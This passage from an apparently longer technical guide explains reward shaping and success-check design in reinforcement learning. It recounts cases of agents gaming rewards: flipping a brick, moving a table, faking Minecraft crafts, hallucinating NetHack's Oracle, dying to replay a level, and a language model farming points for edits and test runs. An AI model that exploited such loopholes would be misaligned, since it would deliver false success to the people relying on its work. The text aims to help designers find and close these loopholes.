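A small example from the slides has a row of states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step to the right, a step right and back again gives a total of 1, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than one that reaches the goal. If the designer instead uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a step to the right gives 2 and a step to the left gives −4. The round trip then totals −2, the same as without shaping.

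The robot arm's grasp bonus also has a potential-based version, with Φ = 1 while the arm holds the block and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.99, grasping the block adds 0.99 to the reward, each step of holding it subtracts 0.01, and letting go subtracts 1. Repeated grasping, which used to add 16.86 to the return, now adds nothing. But a single grasp that leads to success also adds nothing, because the potential returns to 0 when the episode ends. The shaping changes when the agent receives feedback without making any behaviour more valuable overall.

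### Shaping rewards that don't have this form

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary in general. According to their abstract, any other added reward "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process. Parr explains that for every shaping reward that is not potential-based, there is some Markov decision process in which it changes the optimal policy, though that process need not be the designer's own task.

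Suppose a soccer agent earns 0.001 per touch and 100 per goal, in a match that allows at most 1,000 touches. The touches can earn at most 1 in total, so they will hardly distract the agent from scoring. This reward is safe with these numbers, but a longer match or a larger touch bonus could make it unsafe, a risk that potential-based rewards avoid.

A designer who knows the task in detail can also make some changes that are not potential-based without altering the optimal policy. For example, the designer can lower the reward for an action that was already a poor choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. These additional changes are hard to use in practice because the designer has to know which actions are poor before training an agent.

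### The potential as a first guess

Many algorithms learn by keeping a table of estimated Q-values and correcting it after each step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) proves that potential-based shaping has the same effect on such an algorithm as changing the table's starting values.

The proof compares two learners. One starts with the values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the base reward. After a step from s to s′, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, corrects its estimate in proportion to an error. For the learner with shaping, the error is

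r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The other learner's estimates are higher by Φ(s) in state s and by Φ(s′) in state s′. Its error is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same number. If both learners go through the same experiences, they make the same corrections, so their tables always differ by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect a policy that chooses by comparing the actions' values. Wiewiora notes that almost all policies in use work this way, including the most popular exploration methods. The result also extends to Sarsa, the type of algorithm that Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle.

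The equivalence explains why agents can't farm a potential. The potential is only a first guess, which experience gradually corrects. But a bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions when the initial estimates are too low, but grows only polynomially when they are too high and actions are deterministic. Adding the same constant to every state's potential can therefore greatly change how fast an agent learns, although it doesn't change the optimal policy.

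The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, V*(s), the highest expected return available from there. Suppose every move in a grid has a reward of −1 and the agent is ten moves from the goal, so that V* is −10. With shaping, a move towards the goal earns −1 − 9 + 10 = 0, and a move away earns −1 − 11 + 10 = −2, so the agent can recognise a mistake from a single step. A designer who knew V* exactly wouldn't need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate of V*.

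Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues made such estimates for their experiments. In one grid, a move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the number of steps to the goal as the distance divided by 0.8 and used the negative of this number as the potential. They also tried half that potential, which gives the agent a weaker hint.

In another grid, the agent had to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly and n is the number of flags already collected. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of t. The state has to record which flags the agent has collected, or the potential would not be a function of the state. A designer can use the same method to turn most lists of milestones into a shaping reward that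 the agent can't farm.

### Endings, discounts and imperfect learners

The proof leaves a term γ^T·Φ(s_T) at the end of the episode, which the designer must handle. Suppose a climbing robot's potential is its altitude in metres, and the episode ends when it reaches a hut at 50 metres, which earns it 10, or falls off a cliff at 70 metres. Without discounting, and with the final potentials left in place, the hut is worth 60 and the cliff 70. Setting the potential to zero at every ending restores the original values of 10 and 0. Without discounting, a non-zero final potential is harmless if every episode ends in the same state, as in Klassen's row of states, because every policy then receives the same amount.

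Time limits need similar care, because they often stop an episode while the agent is in an ordinary state. Leaving the potential in place rewards the agent for being in a high-potential state when time runs out. This reward is scaled by γ^T, which after 1,000 steps is about 0.00004 at γ = 0.99, too small to matter, but about 0.37 at γ = 0.999. The designer can set the potential to zero at the time limit, but then the agent has to observe how much time is left, or it can't predict the deduction. If the limit exists only for convenience during training, the learning algorithm can instead estimate what the agent would have earned by continuing.

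Parr mentions that practitioners sometimes leave out the discount factor and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). When the potential is minus the distance to the goal, as in the Safety-Gymnasium reward, this only adds a small penalty for being far away. Large positive potentials are more dangerous. Suppose an agent is in a state with a potential of 100 and could finish immediately for a bonus of 50, with the final potential set to zero. In either version, finishing gives a reward of 50 − 100 = −50. The correct form, with γ = 0.99, gives −1 per step for standing still, for a discounted total of −100, so the agent finishes. Without the discount factor, standing still gives 0, so the agent never finishes.

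Other processing of the rewards can also break the cancellation. To keep learning stable, some training programs clip every reward to a range such as −1 to 1. If an agent gains 1 on each of three steps and then falls back to its starting point in a single step, clipping reduces the deduction from 3 to 1, and the agent earns a net 2 each time it repeats the loop.

Even with the right formula, the theorem's guarantee applies to optimal policies, and a neural network with limited training may not find one. Shaping is supposed to change what the agent tries early on, so a misleading potential can leave it stuck with a poor policy. Wiewiora's result doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a table with a separate entry for each state and action. He left continuous states, such as the positions of a robot's joints, for future research.

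*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds that shaping in tasks with several learning agents should be judged by whether it preserves the equilibria, not the optimal policy of a single agent. An equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. A game can have good and bad equilibria, so shaping that preserves all of them might still lead the agents to a bad one.

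Potential-based shaping also does nothing for some methods of training language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that developers commonly set γ to 1 and that nearly all methods assign credit using the full return of an attempt. Suppose a method compares the total rewards of several failed attempts to fix the same bug, all with a base reward of zero and the same starting state. With potential-based shaping, each total is −Φ(s₀), so the attempts are still tied and the method still has nothing to learn from. The points for edits and test runs in *What Broke & Why* broke such ties because they changed the totals by different amounts, which is also why the model could farm them. With this kind of training, a shaping reward can help only if it changes what the training maximises.

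### Novelty bonuses

A novelty bonus like Whidden's depends on the agent's history, because a screen earns a reward the first time but not the second. A potential that depends only on the current state of the game can't reproduce this. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* extends the theorem to shaping rewards that depend on the past. (Intrinsic motivation is the researchers' term for rewards based on the agent's own experience, such as novelty.)

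*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) sets out the conditions. The potential Φ_t at step t may depend on anything that has happened so far, not only on the current state. In an episode of N steps, the expected value of γ^(N−t)·Φ_N − Φ_t must not depend on the agent's action at step t. This expression is the discounted sum of the shaping rewards from step t onwards, after the intermediate terms cancel. Potentials in the ordinary theorem satisfy the condition because Φ_N is zero and the state fixes Φ_t before the agent acts.

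The 2024 work also provides two ways to convert an existing bonus into this form. Both subtract all the accumulated intrinsic reward at the last step of the episode, and one also uses an estimate of the average bonus under the current policy. The proof requires that the bonus at each step not depend on the agent's later actions. Whidden's bonus seems to meet this requirement, since it depends only on the current and earlier screens. A bonus that the designer awards after seeing how the episode turned out would not meet it.

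Without discounting, an agent that earned 5,000 by watching the flowers would lose 5,000 at the end, and one that earned 300 by travelling to the next town would lose 300. Novelty would add nothing to either return, so the returns would differ only by the base reward for progress in the game. Until the agent learns to expect the deduction, however, the bonus still influences what it tries. This helps exploration, but the agent may also watch the flowers for a long time before it learns that doing so is worthless.

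Discounting makes the final deduction much larger. If the earlier bonuses are left unchanged, a single deduction at the end has to cancel their discounted value. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from 1,000 steps earlier requires a deduction of about 23,000. At γ = 0.999, it requires only about 2.7. The optimal policy is the same in both cases, but a neural network will probably have trouble learning from rewards of 1 followed by one enormous penalty. The proof does not address this problem, which is most serious in long games such as Pokémon, where designers need exploration bonuses most.

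The 2025 paper's method allows shaping rewards that depend on the agent's actions while preserving the optimal policies. A simpler alternative is to reduce the bonus during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cites work on robot manipulation and off-road driving in which the guidance dominates early, then fades or changes as the agent improves. Once the bonus reaches zero, the agent can no longer farm it and receives only the base reward. But an agent that has spent most of its training watching flowers may by then explore too little to learn anything else.

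### A faulty base reward

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the base reward, whether or not that reward describes the intended task. The designer therefore has to decide which terms are part of the task and which are only hints. The robot arm's distance term is a hint and can safely become a potential. The energy penalty has to stay in the base reward because the designer wants smooth movement. If the designer used the negative of the total energy spent so far as a potential, the final shaping reward would cancel all the penalties at the end of the episode, and the optimal policy would no longer avoid violent movement.

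For the same reason, adding a shaping reward with a potential based on progress around the course could not have fixed CoastRunners while the game's score remained the base reward. The boat might have learned to follow the course sooner, but circling in the lagoon would still have had a higher return than finishing. To make finishing the best policy, the designers would have had to change the base reward or add a term that is not potential-based.

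The robot arm has the same problem with its success check, which tests the block's height but not its position. Suppose the designer keeps the success bonus of 10 and turns both the distance term and the grasp bonus into potentials. Ignoring energy, lifting the block on the spot at step 30 is worth 7.47 and putting it on the shelf at step 50 is worth 6.11. Shaping changes both values by the same amount, so the difference of 1.36 remains however strongly the shaping rewards movement towards the shelf. Strong shaping might teach the arm to use the shelf first, and a designer who stopped training at that point would think the reward worked. With more training, the arm could still learn to lift the block on the spot instead.

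## Success checks that pass when the task is not done

The robot arm's success check compares only heights, so it passes when the arm lifts the block straight up. Most success checks have a similar weakness because they depend on only a few measured quantities, such as a height or a distance. They pass in every state where those quantities have the right values, including states the designer didn't anticipate.

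Let P be the set of states in which the check passes, and D the set of states in which the task is done. The loophole is the set of states that are in P but not in D. For the robot arm, P contains every state with the block above shelf height, while D contains only the states with the block on the shelf. A state in which the gripper holds the block above shelf height but a metre away from the shelf is therefore in P but not in D. The same definition applies to other checks, such as the unit tests that grade a language model's code.

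A check that fails when the task is done also causes trouble, because the agent gets no reward for doing the task. Suppose a robot arm has to put a block on a shelf, and the check requires the block to be within a millimetre of a marked spot. The arm might put the block on the shelf hundreds of times without learning that this was right. Designers loosen their checks to avoid this problem, but a looser check can also pass in more cases where the task is not done.

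A loophole affects training only if the agent can reach it, and it affects the best policy only if it earns more than the task. Suppose passing the check gives a bonus B and ends the episode. A policy that passes at step t with probability p has an expected return of pγ^(t−1)B. With γ = 0.999, doing the task at step 400 with a probability of 20% is worth 0.13B, and using the loophole at step 100 with a probability of 60% is worth 0.54B. Raising B multiplies both values by the same factor, so a larger success bonus can't fix a faulty success check. (It can stop an agent from farming, because there the bonus competes with other rewards.)

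### A flipped brick and a moved table

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The agent learned nothing when rewarded only for stacked bricks, so they added rewards for earlier stages. One gave 0.25 for a grasp, which the code detected by checking whether the brick was at least 3 cm above the table. They described this as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But the code measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, and the arm passed the check by flipping the brick, which raised that point.

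Krakovna and colleagues' essay gives the impression that the reward grew with the height of the brick's underside. One of them corrected this in a comment on the copy posted to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety. The reward was a fixed amount for having the underside above 3 cm. This explains why the agent didn't put the brick upside down on top of the other one. Doing so would have raised the underside further, but it is much harder and would have earned the same grasping reward.

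Flipping was probably not the best policy under this reward function. Popov and colleagues report that, in 150-step episodes, policies with a mean return over 100 stack the bricks reliably. Returns that high suggest that the agent received each reward at every step while its condition held. Flipping the brick at step 10 would then earn at most 35 over the rest of the episode, while stacking it at step 50 would earn about 100. The agent had settled on the easier reward. In another failure, agents held on to the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

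The obvious fix is to measure the height of the brick's lowest point, which a flip doesn't raise. Popov and colleagues also found a way to do without the grasp check. They started training episodes partway through successful attempts by an existing controller, so the agent was often close to the goal. From these starts, it learned the whole task in a million steps while being rewarded only for stacked bricks. This removes the loopholes in the intermediate checks, but it requires a controller or a person who can already do the task.

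In FetchPush, another simulated task, an arm has to push a block across a table to a target. According to the Farama Foundation's current documentation, the block counts as being at the target when it is less than 5 cm away. A 2018 issue report about the version in OpenAI Gym, a collection of training environments, describes an arm that moved the table instead of pushing the block. Moving the table carries the block to the target if the table can slide and the target stays fixed in the room.

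The task was arguably done, since the block ended up in the right place. Whether these states belong to D depends on whether the designer cares about the table. If so, the designer can fix the table to the floor of the simulation, or measure the positions of both block and target relative to the table, so that sliding it leaves the distance unchanged. The evidence here is an issue report rather than a published experiment, so we can infer little from it about how readily agents learn to slide the table.

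### Minecraft items that the agent had not crafted

In the video game Minecraft, players gather materials and craft them into tools, which they need to gather better materials. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play the game with a mouse and keyboard. A proficient human can need more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to make diamond tools, so an agent that starts with random actions has no realistic chance of making them. The researchers therefore trained a model to imitate people in online videos, then improved it with reinforcement learning.

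Dharna and colleagues describe a loophole in the reward for obtaining items, which the agent received when an item appeared in the player's inventory. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory before the game has filled the crafting grid, the item can appear there without being crafted. This uses no materials, the game doesn't register a crafting event, and the player can't use the item. The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way. Without a real crafting table, it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe or progress to better materials. The researchers suspected that this was the main reason reinforcement learning failed when it started from the general imitation model.

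The agent did not learn the trick when training started from a model that specialised in the first few minutes of human games. That model was better at gathering materials and making simple tools. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent stops using the trick once it regularly reaches more valuable items, because faking the crafting table loses it all the rewards that depend on a real one.

A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose the agent can earn 1 for each item in a long chain. Faking the first item succeeds with probability 0.9 but leads nowhere. Crafting it properly succeeds with probability 0.3, after which the agent makes each further item with probability q if it has made the one before. Without discounting, the expected return from real crafting is

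0.3 × (1 + q + q² + …) = 0.3 / (1 − q)

For a beginner with q = 0.1, this is 0.33, well below the 0.9 from faking. For a skilled agent with q = 0.8, it is 1.5. Faking stops being the better choice at q = 2/3, although the reward function and the glitch are the same throughout. But an agent that keeps faking the first item gets no practice at the later ones, so q may never rise that far. Practice from human games can raise q past this threshold.

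The explanation is plausible but remains an inference. The two models differed in what they had learned from people, and comparing them doesn't show how often a single agent used the glitch as its skill grew.

The designer could fix this directly by rewarding a crafted item only when the game's count of crafting events has gone up, since the glitch does not trigger those events. Mined items would need a separate condition because mining them involves no crafting. The designer could also drop the reward for the crafting table and start with the pickaxe, which requires a real table, but the agent would then get its first reward later.

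### The Oracle in NetHack

Later rewards can discourage an agent from faking an intermediate step, but not from faking the final goal. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down in the NetHack dungeon. Agents received a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, and the software declared the task complete when a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle.

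Earlier methods had made no meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations, so Klissarov and colleagues added an exploration bonus. They asked Llama 2, a language model, to compare pairs of the game's text messages and choose the one that suggested better play. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the agent earned a bonus when it saw a message the network rated highly. The bonus for each message shrank quickly as the message recurred within an episode, which limited how much the agent could gain by triggering it repeatedly.

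With both rewards, the agent was credited with completing the task in about 30% of episodes. (Dharna and colleagues, who cite a later version of the work, give 40%.) But the researchers watched it play and found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made other monsters appear in changing shapes. Then it stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle.

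The exploit depended on the agent not attacking the monster. If the game picks a monster's appearance each turn from 400 equally likely ones, the chance that the monster looks like the Oracle at least once in n turns is 1 − (399/400)ⁿ, which is about 2% for 10 turns and 39% for 200. An agent that killed the monster immediately would have had to find another before the hallucination wore off.

Although the bonus came from a language model, the faulty check was hand-written code. Klissarov and colleagues fixed the check by also requiring that the agent not be hallucinating. Agents trained with both rewards still completed the new task, though less often. The paper calls this version of the task "un-hackable", but one added condition cannot guarantee that.

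Other repairs would not require the designer to anticipate hallucination. The check could read the monster's true identity from the game's internal data instead of its appearance. It could also require the agent to be at least a few levels down, which is always true beside the real Oracle and would have excluded nearly all the fake successes. A condition that the intended solution always meets does not penalize an agent that completes the task, and it can block exploits nobody has foreseen.

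The agent that trained only on the reward of 50 did not find the exploit, and agents with several other exploration bonuses made no meaningful progress either. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers speculated that their bonus made the search more powerful and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. This fits the messages the bonus favoured, which included reports of killing monsters and offers to eat a corpse, so it may have rewarded two of the steps in the exploit. The loophole had always been in the check, but agents that died early or explored little had practically no chance of reaching it.

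More powerful exploration does not fully explain the result. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to the language model but kept nearly the same meaning, the resulting agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. Both agents could explore far enough to complete the task, and the bonus influenced which solution they found. The result shows that a check may have a serious loophole even if many earlier agents have trained on it without exploiting it, but a single game can't establish how capability affects reward hacking in general.

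### A radio that passed as an oscillator

A check can also pass because it observes the result too briefly. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, describe an example from evolutionary search on real hardware. A computer bred circuits of ten transistors, connected them through programmable switches and measured their output. The aim was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. For frequencies above 60 cycles per second, the fitness function was

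fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the signal, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency matches the target. At lower frequencies, the fitness equaled a.

The term a was effectively a shaping reward. In preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation, the search didn't get started, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, including noise. Of the 20 runs that followed, ten produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency, but some others produced amplifiers that picked up radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial.

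The fitness function used 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, so it judged each circuit over 2 milliseconds. The radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well, but the researchers saw on an oscilloscope that the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Here P contains the circuits that look steady for 2 milliseconds, and D contains those that keep oscillating by themselves.

A longer measurement would have exposed many of these circuits, but it would have slowed the search. Setting up a circuit took up to 1 millisecond, letting it settle took 5, and measuring it took 2, so an evaluation lasted about 8 milliseconds. Measuring for 20 milliseconds would have raised the total to 26, and a search that tests many thousands of circuits would have run about three times as long. A faster option is to use the short measurement for most circuits and the long one only for the best.

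Signal strength would also have distinguished the radios from the successful oscillators. The radios produced about 10 to 50 millivolts, whereas all the successful oscillators reached at least 100. Requiring 100 millivolts from the start would have excluded the radios, but it would also have removed the reward for weak signals that the search needed to start. The designer could apply this threshold only at the end, to decide which circuits count as successes.

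Even a longer measurement can fail to show that a circuit depends on equipment around it. Some of the evolved oscillators worked until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. A tester has to change the surroundings while the circuit is running to discover this.

### Adding conditions

After an exploit, designers often add the condition that the exploit violated. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top face of the blue brick. The first requirement excludes a flipped brick, and the second excludes a brick that the arm merely lifts. An arm that holds the brick in place without letting go would still pass unless the check also tests for release.

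Joining a new condition to the old ones with "and" can remove states from P but cannot add any, although the agent may turn to a wrong state that passes both the old and new checks. Replacing a measurement is riskier because it can add states to P. For example, measuring the height of the brick's top face instead of its underside would exclude the flip, but might let the agent pass by standing a long brick on end.

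Adding conditions can also make a check reject correct states. The table shows how three versions of the robot arm's check handle six positions of the block. The first requires the block to be above shelf height. The second also requires it to be within 5 cm horizontally of the shelf's centre. The third adds that the gripper must not be touching the block and that the block must have been still for ten steps.

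| Position of the block | Task done? | Height | Height and position | Height, position, released and still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting in the middle of the shelf | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Resting on the shelf, 8 cm from the centre | Yes | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| In the gripper, a metre from the shelf | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| In the gripper, just above the shelf | No | Pass | Pass | Fail |
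| In the air above the shelf after a throw | No | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Lying on the robot's forearm above the shelf | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The strictest version rejects three of the four wrong positions but still accepts a block on the robot's forearm, because the forearm isn't part of the gripper. It also rejects a block that is properly on the shelf. A better check would require the block to touch the shelf and nothing else, and would use the shelf's outline instead of a distance from its centre. This describes the intended result more directly, and the designer has to guess less about what else the arm might do.

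Each condition also makes success rarer early in training. If an arm that moves at random gets the block above shelf height in one episode out of 1,000, and one in 50 of those episodes also ends with the block on the shelf, the stricter check passes once in 50,000 episodes. The designer may then need more shaping, and any intermediate checks it uses can have loopholes too.

### Checking the order of events

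Some failures are hard to see in the final state. In FetchPush, the block ends up where it should be even when the arm got it there by moving the table. In Minecraft, a fake crafting table looks the same in the inventory as a real one. The designer can instead check the steps that led to the final state. For FetchPush, the code could require the table to stay still throughout the episode and the block to move relative to it. For Minecraft, it could require the necessary materials to disappear from the inventory in the same step in which the tool appears.

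The code has to keep a record that the agent can observe, as it does for a bonus limited to once per episode. The simplest record is a counter, such as the number of steps the block has been still.

Requiring a particular sequence of events may rule out good solutions that the designer didn't expect. If the check for the shelf task requires a grasp, then a lift, then a release, an arm that pushes the block up a ramp onto the shelf would get no reward, even if the designer would have been happy with that. A sequence also gives the agent several events to fake instead of one. It is therefore safer to require only events that the task can't be done without, such as using up the materials for a tool.

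### Testing the check on wrong states

A designer can test a success check without training an agent. In a simulator, the designer can usually place objects and set their speeds directly. The designer lists states in which the task isn't done, sets up each one and runs the check, which should fail every time. The test should also include states in which the task is done, to catch a check that is too strict. The six positions in the table would make a reasonable first test for the robot arm, and they take minutes to set up, whereas training may take days. The designer should rerun the whole test after every change, especially one that replaces a measurement.

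The designer can find useful wrong states by looking for other ways to produce the values the check measures. A brick's underside can be high because the arm has lifted the brick or turned it over. The distance between block and target can be small because the arm has moved the block, the table or the target. If a check depends on history, such as whether the block has stayed still for ten steps, the test has to play a short sequence of actions instead of setting up a single state.

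Random sampling can add cases the designer didn't think of. A program generates many states, keeps those that pass the check and shows them to a person. If one in 1,000 passing states is wrong, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong state. But the result depends on how the program generates the states. Random positions on the first level of NetHack would almost never include a hallucinating character next to a monster that looks like the Oracle, while a trained agent reached that situation in about a third of its episodes.

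Testing is also harder when the loophole depends on an unknown bug. A tester who had never heard of the recipe-book glitch would probably not have thought to close the inventory at exactly the right moment. A more general test could still have caught the glitch during training by trying to use the items that had earned the agent a reward.

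## Penalties, weights and the end of the episode

A reward function can detect every event correctly and still produce the wrong behaviour, because the designer has chosen the wrong rewards and penalties or a bad rule for ending the episode. Suppose a simulated vehicle loses 1 at every step and 50 for a crash, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and has at most 200 steps. Early in training, a vehicle that uses all 200 steps in every episode and reaches the goal in one episode out of ten has an expected return of 0.1 × 100 − 200 = −190. If it crashes at the first step and the episode ends there, its return is higher, at −51.

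Crashing gives the agent a higher total reward because the agent loses nothing more once the episode ends. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) points out that ending an episode is equivalent to staying forever in a state where every reward is zero. This is better than continuing for an agent that would otherwise lose 1 per step, but worse for one that would otherwise gain 1 per step.

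### Crashing to save time

In this example, a vehicle that learns to reach the goal in 40 steps gets a return of 60, which is better than the −51 it gets by crashing immediately. But suppose an episode takes 40 steps when the vehicle succeeds and 200 when it fails. With a success rate of p, the expected return from driving is 60p − 200(1 − p), which is better than −51 only if p is above about 57%. An agent that discovers crashing while its success rate is 10% would have to raise that rate to about 57% before driving became the better choice, and it gets no driving practice if it crashes immediately.

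The obvious fix is a larger crash penalty. With a penalty of 190 or more, the beginner does better by trying. With discounting, the designer can calculate a penalty that is always large enough, because an endless run of −1 rewards adds up to −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 at γ = 0.99 and −1,000 at γ = 0.999. But an agent that stands still for 200 steps gets −200, only 10 less than the beginner gets by trying. With a crash penalty of 1,000, one accidental crash in 100 attempts cancels that difference, and the agent may learn not to move.

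A designer can avoid this by adding the number of remaining steps to the crash penalty. The penalty for a crash at step t is then 50 + (200 − t), so every episode with a crash has a return of −250, however early the crash happens. Here too, the agent has to observe the remaining time.

If an episode can end badly in several ways, the agent may choose the one with the smallest penalty. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), a review of reward functions for self-driving cars, describes one that gives −50 if the episode ends in a collision, −10 if it ends with the car running a red light and −1 if it ends with the car in the wrong lane. With this reward function, a car about to collide could get −1 instead of −50 by leaving its lane first. The review doesn't report that any agent learned to do this.

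Engineers also end episodes early to enforce safety limits. In *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022) trained a controller that keeps a walking exoskeleton upright after a push. In simulation, they ended the episode if the pelvis sank too low, the feet came too close together or a joint hit its mechanical stop too fast. They explain that such endings make an agent cautious as long as rewards are always positive, because an agent that falls then loses all the reward it could still have earned. Otherwise, they write, the agent tends to end the episode on purpose.

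### Surviving instead of moving

A designer might add the same constant to the reward at every step to make rewards positive. This is harmless if every episode has the same length, because every return rises by the same amount. But if the agent can influence the length, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes. The table shows what happens to the vehicle when the designer adds 2 to the reward at every step.

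| Behaviour | −1 per step | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Crash at the first step | −51 | −49 |
| Stand still for 200 steps | −200 | 200 |
| Reach the goal in 40 steps | 60 | 140 |

The added constant makes crashing unattractive, but standing still now earns more than reaching the goal.

Walking robots have a similar problem, because designers often give them a bonus for every step they stay upright. Suppose the bonus is 1, moving forward earns another 2 per step, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. Standing still earns 1,000. A beginner that walks with a 1% chance of falling at each step lasts about 100 steps on average, so it earns about 300. Walking earns more only when the risk of falling is below about 0.28% per step.

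Pardo and colleagues trained an agent with γ = 1 in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that is supposed to hop forward. The agent could not observe how much time was left, and it learned to stand still. Agents that could observe the time moved forward in the same task, so standing still was not the best policy under that reward. The hidden time limit and high discount factor together had made training unstable, and standing still was a safe way to earn at least the bonus for staying alive.

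Designers can lower the bonus, or end the episode when the agent stops making progress. Two of the driving tasks reviewed by Knox and colleagues end episodes this way. One does so if the car stops with no obstacle or red light ahead. The rule works because driving earns positive rewards in that task, and the car loses them by stopping. In a task that penalizes every step, the agent could stop to avoid further penalties.

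### Dying to replay a level

In the Atari game Road Runner, a player runs from a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that other researchers had already found. The agent can repeat part of level 1 by dying at a precise moment, and it earns more points there than on level 2. Level 2 takes a long time to master, so this is another policy that raises a mediocre player's score. Saunders and colleagues call it a local optimum that would never trap a human player.

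The researchers treated any death on level 1 as a catastrophe and tried two ways of preventing it. One was to give the agent a penalty that exceeded the best return it could otherwise get by 15,000, so the exploit could no longer increase its return. The agent died less often but still died sometimes. These deaths must have come from imperfect learning, since no policy that includes them could be optimal. When the researchers investigated the same problem in Pong, the agent kept forgetting how bad the penalised action was and had to try it again.

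The other method blocked fatal actions before they took effect. A person did this for the first four and a half hours, and then a neural network trained on that person's decisions took over. Deaths stayed rare until the agent found a new version of the exploit after 16 million frames. The agent ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote, which the network apparently did not classify as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training data and retrained the network. The death rate then fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without blocking.

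Changing the episode boundary might have been simpler. In Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues counted each lost life as the end of an episode, although the game itself continued. If they had done the same in Road Runner, points collected after a death would not have counted toward the return of the actions that led to it, so the agent would have gained nothing by dying. They do not report trying this.

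### What a fall rule adds to the task

Most simulated humanoids train with a rule that ends the episode when they fall. In *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the episode ends when the base of the robot's body is less than 60 cm above the lowest point where its feet touch the floor. The stated purpose is to keep the agent from exploring states it can't recover from. The rule also rules out crawling, which the reward function might otherwise allow.

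If the reward depends only on forward movement, a robot gets as much reward for moving a metre along the floor as for walking a metre, and it can't fall if it is already on the floor. The designer may not notice that the reward doesn't depend on posture until someone removes the rule that ends the episode when the robot falls. Dharna and colleagues describe a case of this type, in which agents explored unusual walking gaits after researchers removed the usual conditions for resetting the task.

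Designers can have good reasons to remove the rule, for example if the robot has to learn to crawl or get up. *Embrace Collisions* (2025), which trains humanoids to make contact with the ground, points out that lying down counts as a fall only if the robot is supposed to be standing. It therefore compares the robot with a target motion and ends the episode if the robot is too far from the target position when it should have reached it. This puts the posture requirement into the target motion, where the designer can see it. A penalty for low posture would also work, but the designer would have to balance its weight against the reward for speed.

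### Time limits that look like endings

A time limit often stops an episode in which the agent has neither failed nor finished. This matters for algorithms such as Q-learning, which correct their value estimates after every step. If a step gives reward r and leads to a state s′ with the estimated value v(s′), they move the estimate for the previous state towards a target:

target = r, if the episode has really ended

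target = r + γv(s′), otherwise

Pardo and colleagues call it a common mistake to use the first line when only the time limit has stopped the episode. The algorithm then learns that no reward would have followed, although the agent could have carried on.

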